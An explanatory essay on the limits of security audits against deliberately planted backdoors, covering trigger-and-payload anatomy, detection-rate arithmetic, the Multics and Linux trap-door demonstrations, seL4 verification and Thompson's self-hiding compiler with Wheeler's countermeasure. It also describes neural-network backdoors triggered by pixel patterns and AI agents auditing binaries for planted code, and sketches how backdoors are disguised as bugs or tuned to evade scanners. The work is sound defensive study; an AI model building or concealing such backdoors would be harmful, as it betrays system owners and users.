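# Why security audits struggle to find deliberately hidden functions in software and machine-learning systems, and what they can rule out

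## What audits check, and why hidden functions differ from ordinary faults

In a security audit, people or programs examine a system and report what they find. Most audits look for faults that nobody intended, such as a missing check or a password left in the wrong file. A backdoor, called a trap door in older texts, is a function that someone has deliberately hidden in a system without authorisation from its owner or users. A clean result, meaning that the audit found nothing, is weaker evidence against a backdoor than against an ordinary fault. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much weaker.

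### Kinds of audit

In a code review, people read the source code, the text that programmers write, and look for errors. Testers run the system on chosen or random inputs and compare the output with what they expect. Automated analysis uses programs such as static analysers, which examine code without running it, and fuzzers, which run it on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes or odd behaviour. Penetration testers try known attacks on a live system and report which ones gave them access. Certifiers compare a product and its documents with a published standard and issue a certificate if it complies.

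Audits of machine-learning models differ mainly in how much access the auditor has. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine a neural network's internal activity and its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network does. The same terms apply to ordinary software, where white-box access means access to the source code. White-box access helps less with a model than with a program because nobody wrote the weights to be read, and no single weight among billions expresses a hidden rule in the way that a suspicious line of code can.

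Auditors also work to a deadline. *Code auditing is not the same as vulnerability research*, a 2024 essay by a member of a large company's security team, describes code auditing as an effort to improve a piece of code as much as possible in a fixed time, which usually means finding as many bugs as possible. This draws auditors to code with many bugs, but a backdoor is a single item and may sit in tidy code. Wysopal and Eng, two employees of a code-scanning company, complained in their 2007 talk *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* that most security reviews concentrated on vulnerabilities and paid little attention to backdoors. There are still many places to hide a backdoor. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by fuzzing, points out that most modern software depends on thousands of third-party components.

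### Trigger and payload

Computing has never settled on one definition of a backdoor. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed a test of intent, consent and access, all of which must point the same way. For auditors a more useful account is the one by Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, who take the thing apart. Every backdoor has a trigger, the input or condition that switches it on, and a payload, which is what it does once it is on. They add the input source from which the trigger arrives and the privileged state in which the intruder ends up. A login routine is enough to show all four:

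```
function log_in(name, password):
    if password == "kestrel-40-north":     # trigger
        return ACCESS_GRANTED              # payload
    return check_database(name, password)
```

The input source is the password field, and the privileged state is that of a logged-in user. For users who do not know the phrase, the routine behaves exactly as it would without the two marked lines.

Thomas and Francillon distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary fault by comparing three descriptions of a system: what its developer meant to build, what it actually does, and what its users expect. A backdoor appears in the first two but not the third, while an accidental vulnerability appears only in the second. They count a backdoor as detected only when the auditor's own description, built by examining the system, includes the trigger, the payload and the path between them. An auditor who notices an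 odd privileged function but no way to reach it may take it for dead code.

Neural networks can have the same structure without any line of code that corresponds to it. In the simplest kind of backdoor, according to *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), the trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a modified patch of pixels in an image, and the network has learned to produce a wrong output when that pattern appears.

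### What changes when the fault is deliberate

Programmers make accidental faults without regard to what auditors check, but someone who plants a backdoor can read the auditors' checklist first. If reviewers search for hard-coded passwords, the attacker can use something else, and if testers concentrate on the login page, the attacker can hide the backdoor in the code that reads image files. Auditors therefore cannot rely on more checking to find proportionally more backdoors, as they usually hope it will with accidental faults.

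An attacker can also disguise a backdoor as a mistake. In 2003 someone altered a copy of the source code of Linux, the operating-system kernel, adding a condition that contained `current->uid = 0`. In the programming language C, two equals signs compare and one assigns. A hurried reader could mistake the line for a check that the caller is the administrator, whose user number is 0. It actually made the caller the administrator if the caller had first supplied an unusual pair of options. Wysopal and Eng compared this with a 2006 flaw in X.Org, the Unix display software, where a missing pair of brackets let ordinary users reach options meant for the administrator. They thought that flaw was probably an honest error, but said there was no way to be certain.

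More effort alone would not remove that uncertainty. Thomas and Francillon argue that a planted bug is technically indistinguishable from an accidental one, and they call the planted kind a deniable backdoor. Their example is a backdoor that Andriesse and Bos built into the web server Nginx as a demonstration. Its trigger depends on two variables that the program never initializes, so they hold whatever an earlier routine left in the same memory. A malformed request leaves the values that trigger the backdoor. Programmers also make this error by accident. To establish intent, an investigator has to look outside the code, at the log of who changed what and when, or at whether the change had a legitimate purpose.

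An auditor may not need to establish intent, because a vulnerability is worth fixing whoever made it. But when a deliberate vulnerability looks like a mistake, the reviewer files a bug, a developer fixes it, and nobody checks what else the same person contributed.

An audit that removes 90% of accidental bugs has probably removed a good part of the risk, but an opponent who has planted five backdoors needs only one to remain. If auditors find each backdoor with 90% probability, independently of the others, they have a 59% chance of finding all five (0.9^5). In the other 41% of cases, the opponent still has a way in. This calculation somewhat understates the auditors' chances, because finding one unmistakable backdoor would normally prompt a much harder search. That gives the opponent another reason to prefer backdoors that look like mistakes.

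### What a run of successful tests can bound

Testing has one great attraction, which is that it comes with a theory of how much a clean result means. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and that testers pick n inputs at random from the same population. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

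(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Three thousand tests without a failure therefore support the claim that the system fails on at most about one in 1,000 inputs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, provided the series includes more than 30 operations.

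Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning but require higher confidence. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives 4,603 as the number of failure-free trials that supports, at 99% confidence, a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The reactor protection software at Sizewell B in England went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of that size.

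The bound holds only for inputs that arrive in the same proportions as in the tests. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example in which a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of input, for a bound of almost exactly 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. One class received only six of those tests, because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of real use. If it makes up 10.2% instead, the bound rises to about 40 in 1,000, even though the software has not changed, because six tests provide very little evidence about that class. Another 300 tests on that class would have kept the bound to a little over 2 in 1,000.

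With a backdoor, the mismatch is as bad as it can be, because testing covers none of the inputs that contain the trigger, and the opponent decides how often they occur in real use. A trigger of 64 specific bits, the size of eight typed characters, has 2^64 possible values, so a random search would need about 1.8 × 10^19 tries on average to find it. At a million tries a second, that would take roughly 585,000 years. The 3/n bound remains correct for random inputs, where the failure rate is minute, but the failure rate on the opponent's inputs is 100%.

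Reactor testing also assumes that testers will recognise a failure when it happens, an assumption that backdoors can violate. Every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so it is obvious when the reactor fails to shut down. But if a backdoor's payload copies a secret key to a place where no tester looks, the test would be recorded as a pass even if it triggered the backdoor.

Auditors do not have to search at random. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of a program and vary those further, and anyone who reads the login routine above will spot the phrase at once. These methods avoid the 585,000-year search, but the 3/n rule does not apply to them, so auditors can no longer use it to put a number on a clean result.

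### What a clean result is worth

Reviewers of drug trials face a similar problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling the results of drug trials, advises readers to ask two questions when a report lists no adverse events: how many patients the researchers studied, and how thorough their detection methods were. The 3/n rule deals with the number of patients. Thoroughness corresponds to an audit's detection rate, the share of existing hidden functions that its method finds.

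Bayes' rule shows how the detection rate enters. Let π be the probability of a backdoor before the audit, d the detection rate, and f the false positive rate, meaning how often the method raises an alarm on a system that has no hidden function. After a clean result the probability of a backdoor is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 10,000 systems have a backdoor, a prior probability of 1%, and the audit method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 50% of the backdoors, it misses 50, which remain among the 9,950 systems with clean results. Each of those systems then has about a 0.5% chance of containing a backdoor. At a detection rate of 90%, 10 backdoored systems remain among 9,910, or about 0.1%. If the method cannot detect this kind of backdoor at all, the probability stays at 1%.

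A second clean audit halves the probability again only if the reasons it might miss a hidden function differ from the first audit's. If two teams run the same scanner, the second audit misses whatever the first missed, so it doesn't lower the probability further.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled them, and gave the compiled programs, without source code, to AI agents with reverse-engineering tools. They report that the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the detection tasks, and that the models they tried raised false alarms 28% of the time on clean programs. In the fuller results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, GPT-5.2-Codex at its "xhigh" setting reached a 46% detection rate with no false positives, close to the 50% case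 above. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 49% with 17% false positives. At those rates, if 1% of programs had backdoors, about three in a hundred alarms would be correct.

In one of the failures, the team had added a seven-line backdoor to dnsmasq, a program that hands out network addresses, and had not tried to disguise it. The added lines made the program run the contents of a certain field in an incoming message as a command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function and the call that runs commands, but it concluded that this was the program's ordinary script handling and moved on without checking where the commands came from.

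Grabowski and colleagues say that their backdoors were not sophisticated and that a skilled human analyst could find them fairly easily. The 49% figure therefore does not apply to a careful opponent, and it is hard to see what experiment would supply one that does. The testers would have to plant backdoors as skillfully as the opponent would, without knowing who the opponent is. Real cases do not supply the figure either, because statistics leave out backdoors that nobody has found. Thomas and Francillon analyzed eleven real backdoors and found that all were explicit, with nothing deniable about them. This may mean that most people who plant backdoors are careless, or equally that the careless ones are the ones who get caught. Among the discovered backdoors that Wysopal and Eng list, one in the network tool TCP Wrappers lasted less than 12 hours, and one in the database Interbase lasted more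 than seven years, until the release of the source code exposed it.

A detection rate depends on both the method and the opponent. Someone who can run the auditor's scanner themselves can keep revising the backdoor until the scanner no longer flags it, so that scanner's detection rate against that person is zero.

### What Rice's theorem and Cohen's result prove

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it hides a function. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The same limit applies to any question about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

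The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever opens a hidden door. Take any harmless calculation Q and write a program that runs Q and then opens the door. This program opens the door if and only if Q finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such Q ever finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, reached a similar result for viruses, which are programs that infect other programs. If a perfect detector D existed, someone could write a program that runs D on itself, infects other programs if D classes it as harmless, and does nothing if D classes it as a virus. D would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists tasks that researchers have proved undecidable in the same sense, including detecting trigger-based behaviour,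 which is even closer to the problem of backdoors.

These results rule out a single procedure that handles *all* programs and never errs, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. For a short login routine, a competent person can prove that only a correct password leads to access. The results also allow checkers that sometimes return "unknown", or that reject some harmless programs in order to miss fewer bad ones. Cohen recognized that every virus can be detected by some scheme, but also that every scheme can be evaded by some virus. The second point is more troubling for auditors because their opponent usually acts last. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that one has to redefine the problem and aim for methods that work well in practice.

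Neither theorem applies directly to a single pass through a neural network of fixed size, because the network has only finitely many possible inputs. An auditor could in principle check them all, but cryptographic constructions can make this require more computation than any realistic computer could perform.

### The three claims an audit report can make

When auditors report that they found nothing, they are describing the result of their search, and the statement remains true even if someone discovers a backdoor a year later. Its value as evidence depends on how often their methods detect backdoors that are present. A reader who knows neither the methods nor how they perform on planted examples cannot tell whether the report should lower the estimated probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.1% or leave it unchanged.

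Auditors may claim that nothing of a certain kind exists within a certain scope, for example that no path through a given version of the login module grants access without calling the password check. This is a claim about the system, and one counterexample refutes it. To justify it, the auditors have to cover the whole scope, by proof or by checking every case. Even if the claim is true, the system could still contain a backdoor of another kind, or one in a component outside the scope. How useful the claim is therefore depends on how well the kind and scope match what an opponent could do.

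Proving that a system does exactly what its specification says rules out every kind of hidden function, provided that the specification is complete. This requires a specification precise enough for mathematical proof, and a proof that covers the program that actually runs. The proof must also show that the system does nothing beyond the specification. If it shows only that the login routine accepts every correct password, the routine that also accepts the hidden phrase would pass. Even a full proof does not check the specification itself, so if the opponent helped write it, the backdoor can be part of what the system is supposed to do.

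## The trap door planted in Multics in the 1970s

In the early 1970s two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, hid trap doors in Multics, a commercial operating system, to find out whether anyone would notice. Multics let many people share one large computer while keeping their files apart. Honeywell sold it, and much of the development took place on a machine at MIT. In their 2002 retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell describe it as the most secure operating system the industry then offered.

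The Air Force wanted people with Secret and Top Secret clearances to share a Multics machine at the Pentagon. It proposed a project to strengthen the system first, but Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough. Karger and Schell looked for evidence that it was not. They found accidental flaws that gave an ordinary user control of the whole system, but they expected a foreign intelligence service to prefer getting malicious code into the product and letting the manufacturer deliver it. By planting their own trap doors, they could test whether quality assurance would catch such code and whether customers would receive it.

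### Getting the code in

Karger and Schell bought computer time at MIT as ordinary customers, without a privileged account, and used the flaws they had found to bypass the system's controls. They rehearsed on another Multics machine, at the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, to make fewer conspicuous mistakes at MIT. Multics recorded when each file had last changed, and they falsified those records afterwards.

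The first trap door went into the version of Multics for the 645 computer, a machine Honeywell was phasing out. Honeywell never distributed the altered version. The trap door opened only for someone who supplied a secret key, which Karger and Schell regard as the mark of a professional. If it had needed no key, an ordinary user might eventually have triggered it by accident, and an unexplained crash or unexpected privilege would have started an investigation. A long key makes it practically impossible for users or testers to open the trap door by chance.

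The second trap door went into the development system for the 6180, the 645's successor. Multics arranged programs in numbered rings, with the core of the operating system in ring 0. The trap door was in the routine that set which rings could use a given piece of memory. Karger and Schell had disarmed it, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous.

### Shipment and discovery

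Honeywell shipped Multics with the trap door that Karger and Schell had planted, and the two confirmed it was present on the 6180 computer in the basement of the Pentagon. Their report on the evaluation, published in June 1974, hinted briefly at the trap door, but the hint led nobody to it. By their account, it came to light about a year later, during an intensive security audit at General Motors, because the altered routine returned an odd error.

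A member of the General Motors support team remembered the episode a little differently. Honeywell's developers phoned and asked him to try nonexistent ring numbers in the command that sets the rings, then explained the alteration. He recalled that the routine reported granting the highest privilege but had not done so. If he was right, the trigger was an invalid value of the kind a thorough auditor tries on purpose, and it was much easier to hit than a long secret key. That would explain how an audit found it.

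One shipped trap door is too few to estimate a detection rate, but it does show that the manufacturer's checks missed a real alteration in a security routine and that the alteration reached at least two customers. The discovery offers auditors only limited encouragement, because they found the trap door through a clumsy side effect. The routine did not return its usual error, and whoever planted the trap door could have removed that clue by making it do so.

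Anderson, Irvine and Schell make a stronger claim in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare* (2004). They write that the manufacturer could not find some of the trap doors of that period even when it knew of them and had details of how they worked. They cite the 2002 retrospective for this, but in that paper Karger and Schell mention only the brief hint in the published report.

Tom Van Vleck, who helped design Multics, contradicts this account in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*. He acknowledges that the Air Force team broke into the earlier machine and says they handed him his own password on a slip of paper. But he states that nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180 Multics. He last updated the page in October 2002, and its references include the paper in which Karger and Schell describe such a back door.

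Karger and Schell are the better witnesses on whether an unauthorised alteration reached customers, because they planted it and then checked the Pentagon's copy. The General Motors recollection supports them, including on discussions with Honeywell about how to notify other sites. Van Vleck may not have counted a disarmed trap door as a back door. Karger and Schell also seem to exclude disarmed trap doors when they write that they left none behind after the analysis, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with a discovery a year after their report. But none of the three says this, and Van Vleck may never have revised an old sentence.

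### Eleven statements in Linux

Nearly thirty years later, Anderson, a naval officer at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, repeated the exercise on a system then in use, with Schell as one of his advisers. In *A Demonstration of the Subversion Threat* (2002), he altered the Linux kernel on a file server, which lets users open files over a network as though the files were on their own computers. The kernel checks each request against the file's permissions. Anderson added a condition before that check so that, when the trap door is on, one chosen user passes the check for every file on the server.

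The switch is in an unrelated part of the kernel, the code that handles damaged network packets. Each packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect errors in transit, and the kernel normally discards a packet whose checksum is wrong. Anderson's version first compares the wrong checksum with values he chose. A match turns the trap door on for whichever user number the packet contains, even if the server has no account with that number, and another packet turns it off. The whole alteration took eleven statements of C code in a kernel of millions of lines.

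Tests of the file server's documented features would not have revealed the trap door, because it stays off until someone sends the packet and then affects only one user. An administrator checking the list of running programs would not have seen it either, because the code runs inside the kernel.

The trigger was weak. A checksum of this type has 65,536 possible values and Anderson's kernel responded to two of them, so a tester who sent packets with random wrong checksums would have turned the trap door on about once in 33,000 tries. But the tester would have noticed nothing unless they requested a forbidden file as the user whose number was in that packet. Anderson points out that a real attacker could make the trigger as long as they liked.

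Someone who read the source code could have found the alteration. Anderson had not tried to hide it, and he concedes that anyone who looks there can see two new variables and an extra condition in a security check. Comparing the software with a copy known to be clean would also have exposed it, if the customer had such a copy. Linux vendors published checksums for their downloads, but a customer who gets the software and the checksum from the same place has little reason to trust one more than the other.

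The demonstration shows that one student could write working code of this kind. Anderson reported no trial in which anyone searched for the code, so the demonstration provides no evidence of how often reviewers would miss it. His unqualified statement that source code inspection will fail to reveal a trap door is therefore an argument about better-hidden trap doors.

### The case for a kernel small enough to prove

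Anderson and colleagues generalized that argument two years later. An attacker needs the means, a motive and an opportunity. They reason that the necessary skills are common and that deterrence cannot work on attackers nobody detects, so defenders have to remove the opportunity. Background checks and locked offices help, but they would be enough only if everyone who ever handled the system were trustworthy.

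They argue that inspecting the finished product does not close the gap. The source code may not contain the trap door if the attacker altered the compiled program or, as the 1974 report had already suggested, the compiler. A trap door in the source may still go unnoticed, because developers tend to leave code alone if they do not understand it and it causes no trouble. To show the limits of testing, they borrow an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a device that adds two 72-bit numbers. A tester who does not know how the device works inside has to try all 2^144 pairs of numbers to be sure that it never goes wrong.

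In practice, an engineer would build the device by linking 72 small adders, each of which takes two bits and a carry from its neighbour. Each adder has eight possible inputs, so 576 tests cover them all, leaving only the wiring to check. The complete device is no simpler, but its structure lets someone show that it is right for every input. Anderson and colleagues want the security-critical part of an operating system to have such a structure, and they describe this approach as the only known technique that can deal with planted code.

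They call that part the security kernel, an idea Schell had proposed in the early 1970s. The kernel decides whether a program may read or change data. It has to meet three requirements: no program can tamper with it, every access goes through it, and it is small enough for people to analyse completely. Schell later recalled that colleagues at a workshop in Princeton treated the proposal rather like one for a perpetual-motion machine, because he claimed the kernel would enforce its rules even if an enemy had written all the other programs.

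In 1985 the US Department of Defense turned the idea into a standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for its cover. Its highest rating was Class A1. As Anderson summarises the requirements, the developers of an A1 system had to produce a chain of evidence:

1. a mathematical model of the security policy, for example that information never flows from Top Secret to Secret;
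2. a formal specification of everything the kernel does at its boundary, including its error messages, with a proof that it obeys the model;
3. a mapping of all the kernel's source code to that specification;
4. control over the compiler, the master copies and the delivery, so that customers could confirm they had received the version that the evaluators examined.

The third step is supposed to expose a trap door, because the trap door's code corresponds to nothing in the specification. The odd error at General Motors would have been such a discrepancy. Multics never went through this process. The Air Force stopped work on a kernel for it in August 1976, and the enhanced version that Honeywell sold earned a B2 rating in 1985, two classes below A1.

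Developers built systems to this standard, including the GEMSOS kernel and BLACKER, a set of devices for securing a military network. These systems show that the method was feasible, but not how well it catches planted code. Anderson and colleagues cite no case in which someone hid a function in an A1 system to test whether evaluators would find it. Schell was also judging his own idea, since he had proposed the security kernel and helped design GEMSOS.

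The mapping step is also open to some doubt, because people carry it out by reading source code, which Anderson and colleagues elsewhere reject as a safeguard. Their partial answer is that the readers of an A1 kernel have much less code to cover and must find a reason for every line. This should expose an extra function with no purpose, but it is less likely to expose a bug planted in a line that has a purpose, like the missing equals sign in the Linux alteration of 2003. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that the result is not a proof in the absolute sense.

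### What the seL4 proof adds

In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, replaced human reading of the code with a proof that a computer could check. Their kernel, seL4, had about 8,700 lines of C, and they proved that this code can do only what its specification allows. The proof covers all inputs, so it would fail if any input, including a secret key of any length, made the code grant access that the specification forbids. It would also fail if a planted bug that looked like an honest mistake had the same effect.

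Anderson and colleagues had objected that proofs about code dealt with single modules and left open how the modules worked together. The seL4 proof also overcomes this objection, because it treats the kernel's C code as a whole.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct, so an attacker could have hidden a function in any of them without invalidating the proof. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removes the need to trust the compiler there. Further proofs showed that the specification prevents programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission, as long as the permissions are assigned correctly. These proofs do not cover timing leaks, in which one program signals to another by how long it takes to do something.

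Very little software has a proof like this because it takes so much work. The team spent around 20 person-years on it, including developing the tools, or one person-year for every 435 lines of C. At that rate a million lines would take 2,300 person-years, and Linux is far larger than that. Verifiers therefore keep the kernel small and leave everything else outside the proof.

On a system built on seL4, the network code and the file service that Anderson altered would run outside the verified kernel. His two fragments communicated through variables that any part of the Linux kernel could read. seL4 would block that connection if the designers gave the two programs separate memory. An attacker who could alter the file service would not need the shared variables, because the service already receives requests from the network and one of them could carry the trigger. The kernel would still confine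 the damage to the files that the service is allowed to open, which on a file server may be all of them.

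## The compiler that hid its own alteration

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. A compiler translates source code into machine code, which a processor runs. Auditors usually review the source code, but users usually receive only the compiled program. If the compiler adds something during translation, users run code that the auditors did not review.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how to alter a compiler so that it plants a backdoor in another program. The alteration does not appear in any source code, including the compiler's own.

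### How the alteration disappears from the source

Thompson starts with an old programming puzzle, which is to write a program that outputs its own source code. The trick also works in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A program can reproduce its own text by storing a description of that text and printing it twice, once as data and once as text. Thompson points out that the program can carry any amount of extra material and will reproduce that too.

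He then shows that a compiler's program file can contain information that its source code lacks. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing version to compile each new one. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, which the computer stores as a number. The compiler's source code can define `\n` as `\n` without giving the number, because the existing compiler fills it in. To add `\v` for the vertical tab, a programmer has to write its number, 11, in the source code, compile the compiler once and install the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`. The source code no longer contains the number, but each later version of the compiler gets it from the version before.

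Thompson used the same method to hide a backdoor. He added two rules to the compiler, which in outline look like this:

```
when compiling a program:
    if it is the login program:    make it accept a second password
    if it is the compiler itself:  add both of these rules
    otherwise:                     translate it faithfully
```

On its own, the login rule would soon be found, because anyone who read the compiler's source code would see it. The rule about the compiler lets the attacker remove that evidence. The attacker compiles the altered source code once, installs the resulting compiler and then restores the original source code. When someone compiles that clean source code, the installed compiler adds both rules to the new compiler. The new compiler then adds the second password when it compiles the login program.

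An auditor could now read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler and correctly find nothing wrong. Recompiling both would not help, because the auditor would have to use the altered compiler.

### From the Air Force report to a working compiler

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer identify. It was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, the 1974 report by Karger and Schell, the two officers who had planted the Multics trap doors. In their retrospective, they say that they gave Thompson a new copy after his lecture appeared, and that he corrected the citation in a reprint.

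If someone alters only a program's machine code, recompiling from source removes the alteration, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code for this purpose. In their report, Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker could alter the compiler for PL/I, the language of most of the Multics core. That compiler was also written in PL/I, so the trap door could survive even when someone recompiled the compiler. They estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as their other trap doors, and thought a foreign agent would regard even several hundred times their listed costs as nominal.

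Thompson built his version and tried it on another group at Bell Labs. Accounts of what happened next conflict. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody ever detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes that cites online comments, reports that someone noticed the compiler's program file growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. That person rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a readable form of machine code, and unknowingly removed the alteration. Both accounts are second-hand. If the notes are right, a side effect exposed Thompson's backdoor, much as an odd error exposed the one at General Motors.

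### What is left of a source review

Even after a perfect review of the source code, auditors therefore cannot be certain what the running program does. They may correctly report that no path through the login module's source code bypasses the password check, while the running program accepts a second password. Their finding applies to the program only if they also have evidence that the program corresponds to the source code.

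Auditors could look for that evidence in the machine code, but Wheeler considers it impractical to repeatedly review an industrial compiler's machine code in depth. They would also need tools to display the code, such as a disassembler, which turns it into readable instructions. According to Wheeler, Thompson altered the disassembler to hide the attack.

Developers keep changing the login program and the compiler, and after a large enough change, the hidden rules may no longer match them. But Wheeler notes that an altered compiler makes it easier for the attacker to get back into the developers' systems and update the rules.

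### Checking one compiler with another

In 1998 Henry Spencer briefly suggested using a second compiler to expose such an alteration. Wheeler developed the idea, named it diverse double-compiling, and proved that it works under stated assumptions. It relies on the principle that a program's output should depend on its source code, whichever compiler translated it. Two correct compilers will produce different machine code for a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, but both versions will print 4.

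A compiler is also a program, and its output is a program file. Two different compilers can turn the source code of GCC, a widely used C compiler, into two GCCs with different machine code. Those two GCCs should still produce identical files from the same input.

In his largest test, Wheeler checked a program file of GCC 3.0.4 with icc 11.0, a compiler from Intel. Including a preliminary check, the method compiles the GCC source code three times:

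| Compilation | Compiler used | Result compared with the GCC file under test |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | The GCC under test | Should match, even if that GCC is altered |
| First | Intel's icc | Almost certainly differs, because icc generates different machine code |
| Second | The GCC that icc produced | Should match if the GCC under test is faithful to its source |

The preliminary check shows only that the auditors have recreated the original build conditions. An altered compiler passes this check because it copies its alteration into the result. It also passes GCC's routine self-test, in which developers build the compiler three times and compare the last two versions.

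Only the last comparison can expose Thompson's alteration. Unless icc contains the same hidden rules, the GCC it produces will be free of them, and so will the file that this GCC produces. An altered GCC contains them, so the two files will differ.

The GCC in this test had compiled its own source code. If an earlier compiler had built it instead, the auditors would have compiled that earlier compiler's source code with icc, then used the resulting compiler to compile GCC.

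### What Wheeler's proof assumes

The auditors have to justify several assumptions before they can rely on a match:

- Nothing in the second compiler, the computers or the comparison tool interferes with the result, and the auditors have obtained the right files.
- The second compiler interprets the source code as its authors intended, including any nonstandard features of the language.
- The compiler that the source code describes is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input.

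An automated theorem prover found the proofs, and a separate program checked them. The proofs show that if the files match, the program file always behaves as its source code specifies, provided that the machine running it works correctly. They also show that a faithful compiler will produce a match under the right conditions. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption has failed, but the cause may be harmless.

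In his first test, published in 2005, Wheeler checked tcc, a small C compiler, using GCC as the second compiler, and the files differed. He eventually traced the differences to two harmless causes, a bug in how tcc handled certain numbers and two unused bytes that tcc never set. After he patched both, the files matched. GCC had also built the first tcc in the chain, so the test could not have exposed an alteration that originated in GCC.

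Only one test included a deliberately altered compiler. Goerigk, a compiler-verification researcher, had written two Lisp compilers, one of which changed a login program as Thompson's had. Both could reproduce themselves, and both produced the same code for an ordinary mathematical function. Diverse double-compiling produced a match for the correct compiler and a mismatch for the altered one, and the differences included references to the login program. One known example is not enough to estimate a detection rate, so the case for the method rests on the proof and its assumptions.

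The GCC test showed that the method also works on a large compiler, but it did not check a GCC file that users of Fedora, a Linux distribution, were running. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to regenerate compilers that Fedora had shipped, but failed because Fedora had not recorded everything needed to rebuild them. Wheeler then built a GCC file for the test. It did not match at first, partly because GCC's build process had not recompiled a library that it should have. Once he corrected the process, the files were identical.

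### What a match leaves unchecked

A match does not show that the compiler's source code is harmless. If that code includes instructions for planting a backdoor, a compiler built faithfully from it will plant one. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio quietly inserted usage-tracking calls into the programs it compiled. Wheeler's method would not typically detect this. Auditors would still have to find such behaviour themselves, but the method lets them look for it in the source code, which is much easier to review than machine code.

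They also have to repeat the check for each version. Wheeler describes an attack in which version 1 of a compiler is clean and has passed the check. The attacker adds Thompson's rules to the source code of version 2, uses version 2 to build version 3, and removes the rules from version 3's source code. Reviewers who read only the source code of versions 1 and 3 will find nothing, but version 3's program file still contains the rules. Wheeler says it is safest to check every release before anyone uses it as a compiler. If that is impractical, he recommends checks at unpredictable times.

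### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

Reproducible builds are meant to solve problems like Fedora's missing records. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code under the same recorded conditions gets the same program file, bit for bit. Developers have to record which tools they used and exclude timestamps and other accidental differences from the result. Debian, another Linux distribution, has worked on this since 2013 and can now reproduce most of its packages. Without reproducible builds, auditors may be unable to connect a product to its source code, as happened to the British evaluators of Huawei's equipment.

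If outsiders rebuild a program and get the same file, an attacker cannot have altered only the copy on the developer's build machine. But a rebuild reproduces anything hidden in its inputs. When an attacker alters the release files that everyone builds from, as in the XZ Utils case of 2024, the backdoor ends up in every copy. The same happens if everyone uses the same altered compiler.

In a bootstrappable build, developers build the compiler from source, along with the compiler that built it, and so on back to a starting program small enough for a person to check. In 2022 the Linux distribution GNU Guix became able to build its software from a 357-byte starting program. That program is used to build a series of increasingly capable tools, up to a C compiler, and then everything else.

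The series can be long because simple compilers often cannot handle the source code of modern ones. The small compiler tcc can compile GCC only up to version 4.7, so developers use that version to build newer ones. Circular dependencies add to the difficulty, since the build tool Gradle needs the Kotlin language, and building Kotlin requires both Kotlin and Gradle. Even after developers resolve these dependencies, reviewers have to read much more than 357 bytes, because any stage's source code could contain a backdoor.

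### The second compiler and the hardware

Wheeler argues that auditors using diverse double-compiling need to trust the second compiler only for this particular check, so it can even be malicious in other ways. To produce a false match, it would have to contain an alteration with exactly the same effect as the one in the compiler under test. The attacker would have to arrange this without knowing which compiler the auditors will choose, and the auditors can choose several or write their own. If they used the second compiler for everything, they would lose this advantage, because they would again depend on a single compiler with nothing to check it against.

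This reply is strongest when auditors can choose from many independent compilers. If a language has only two, an attacker can easily guess which one they will use. Wheeler himself compares a match to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, unless someone has proved the second compiler trustworthy.

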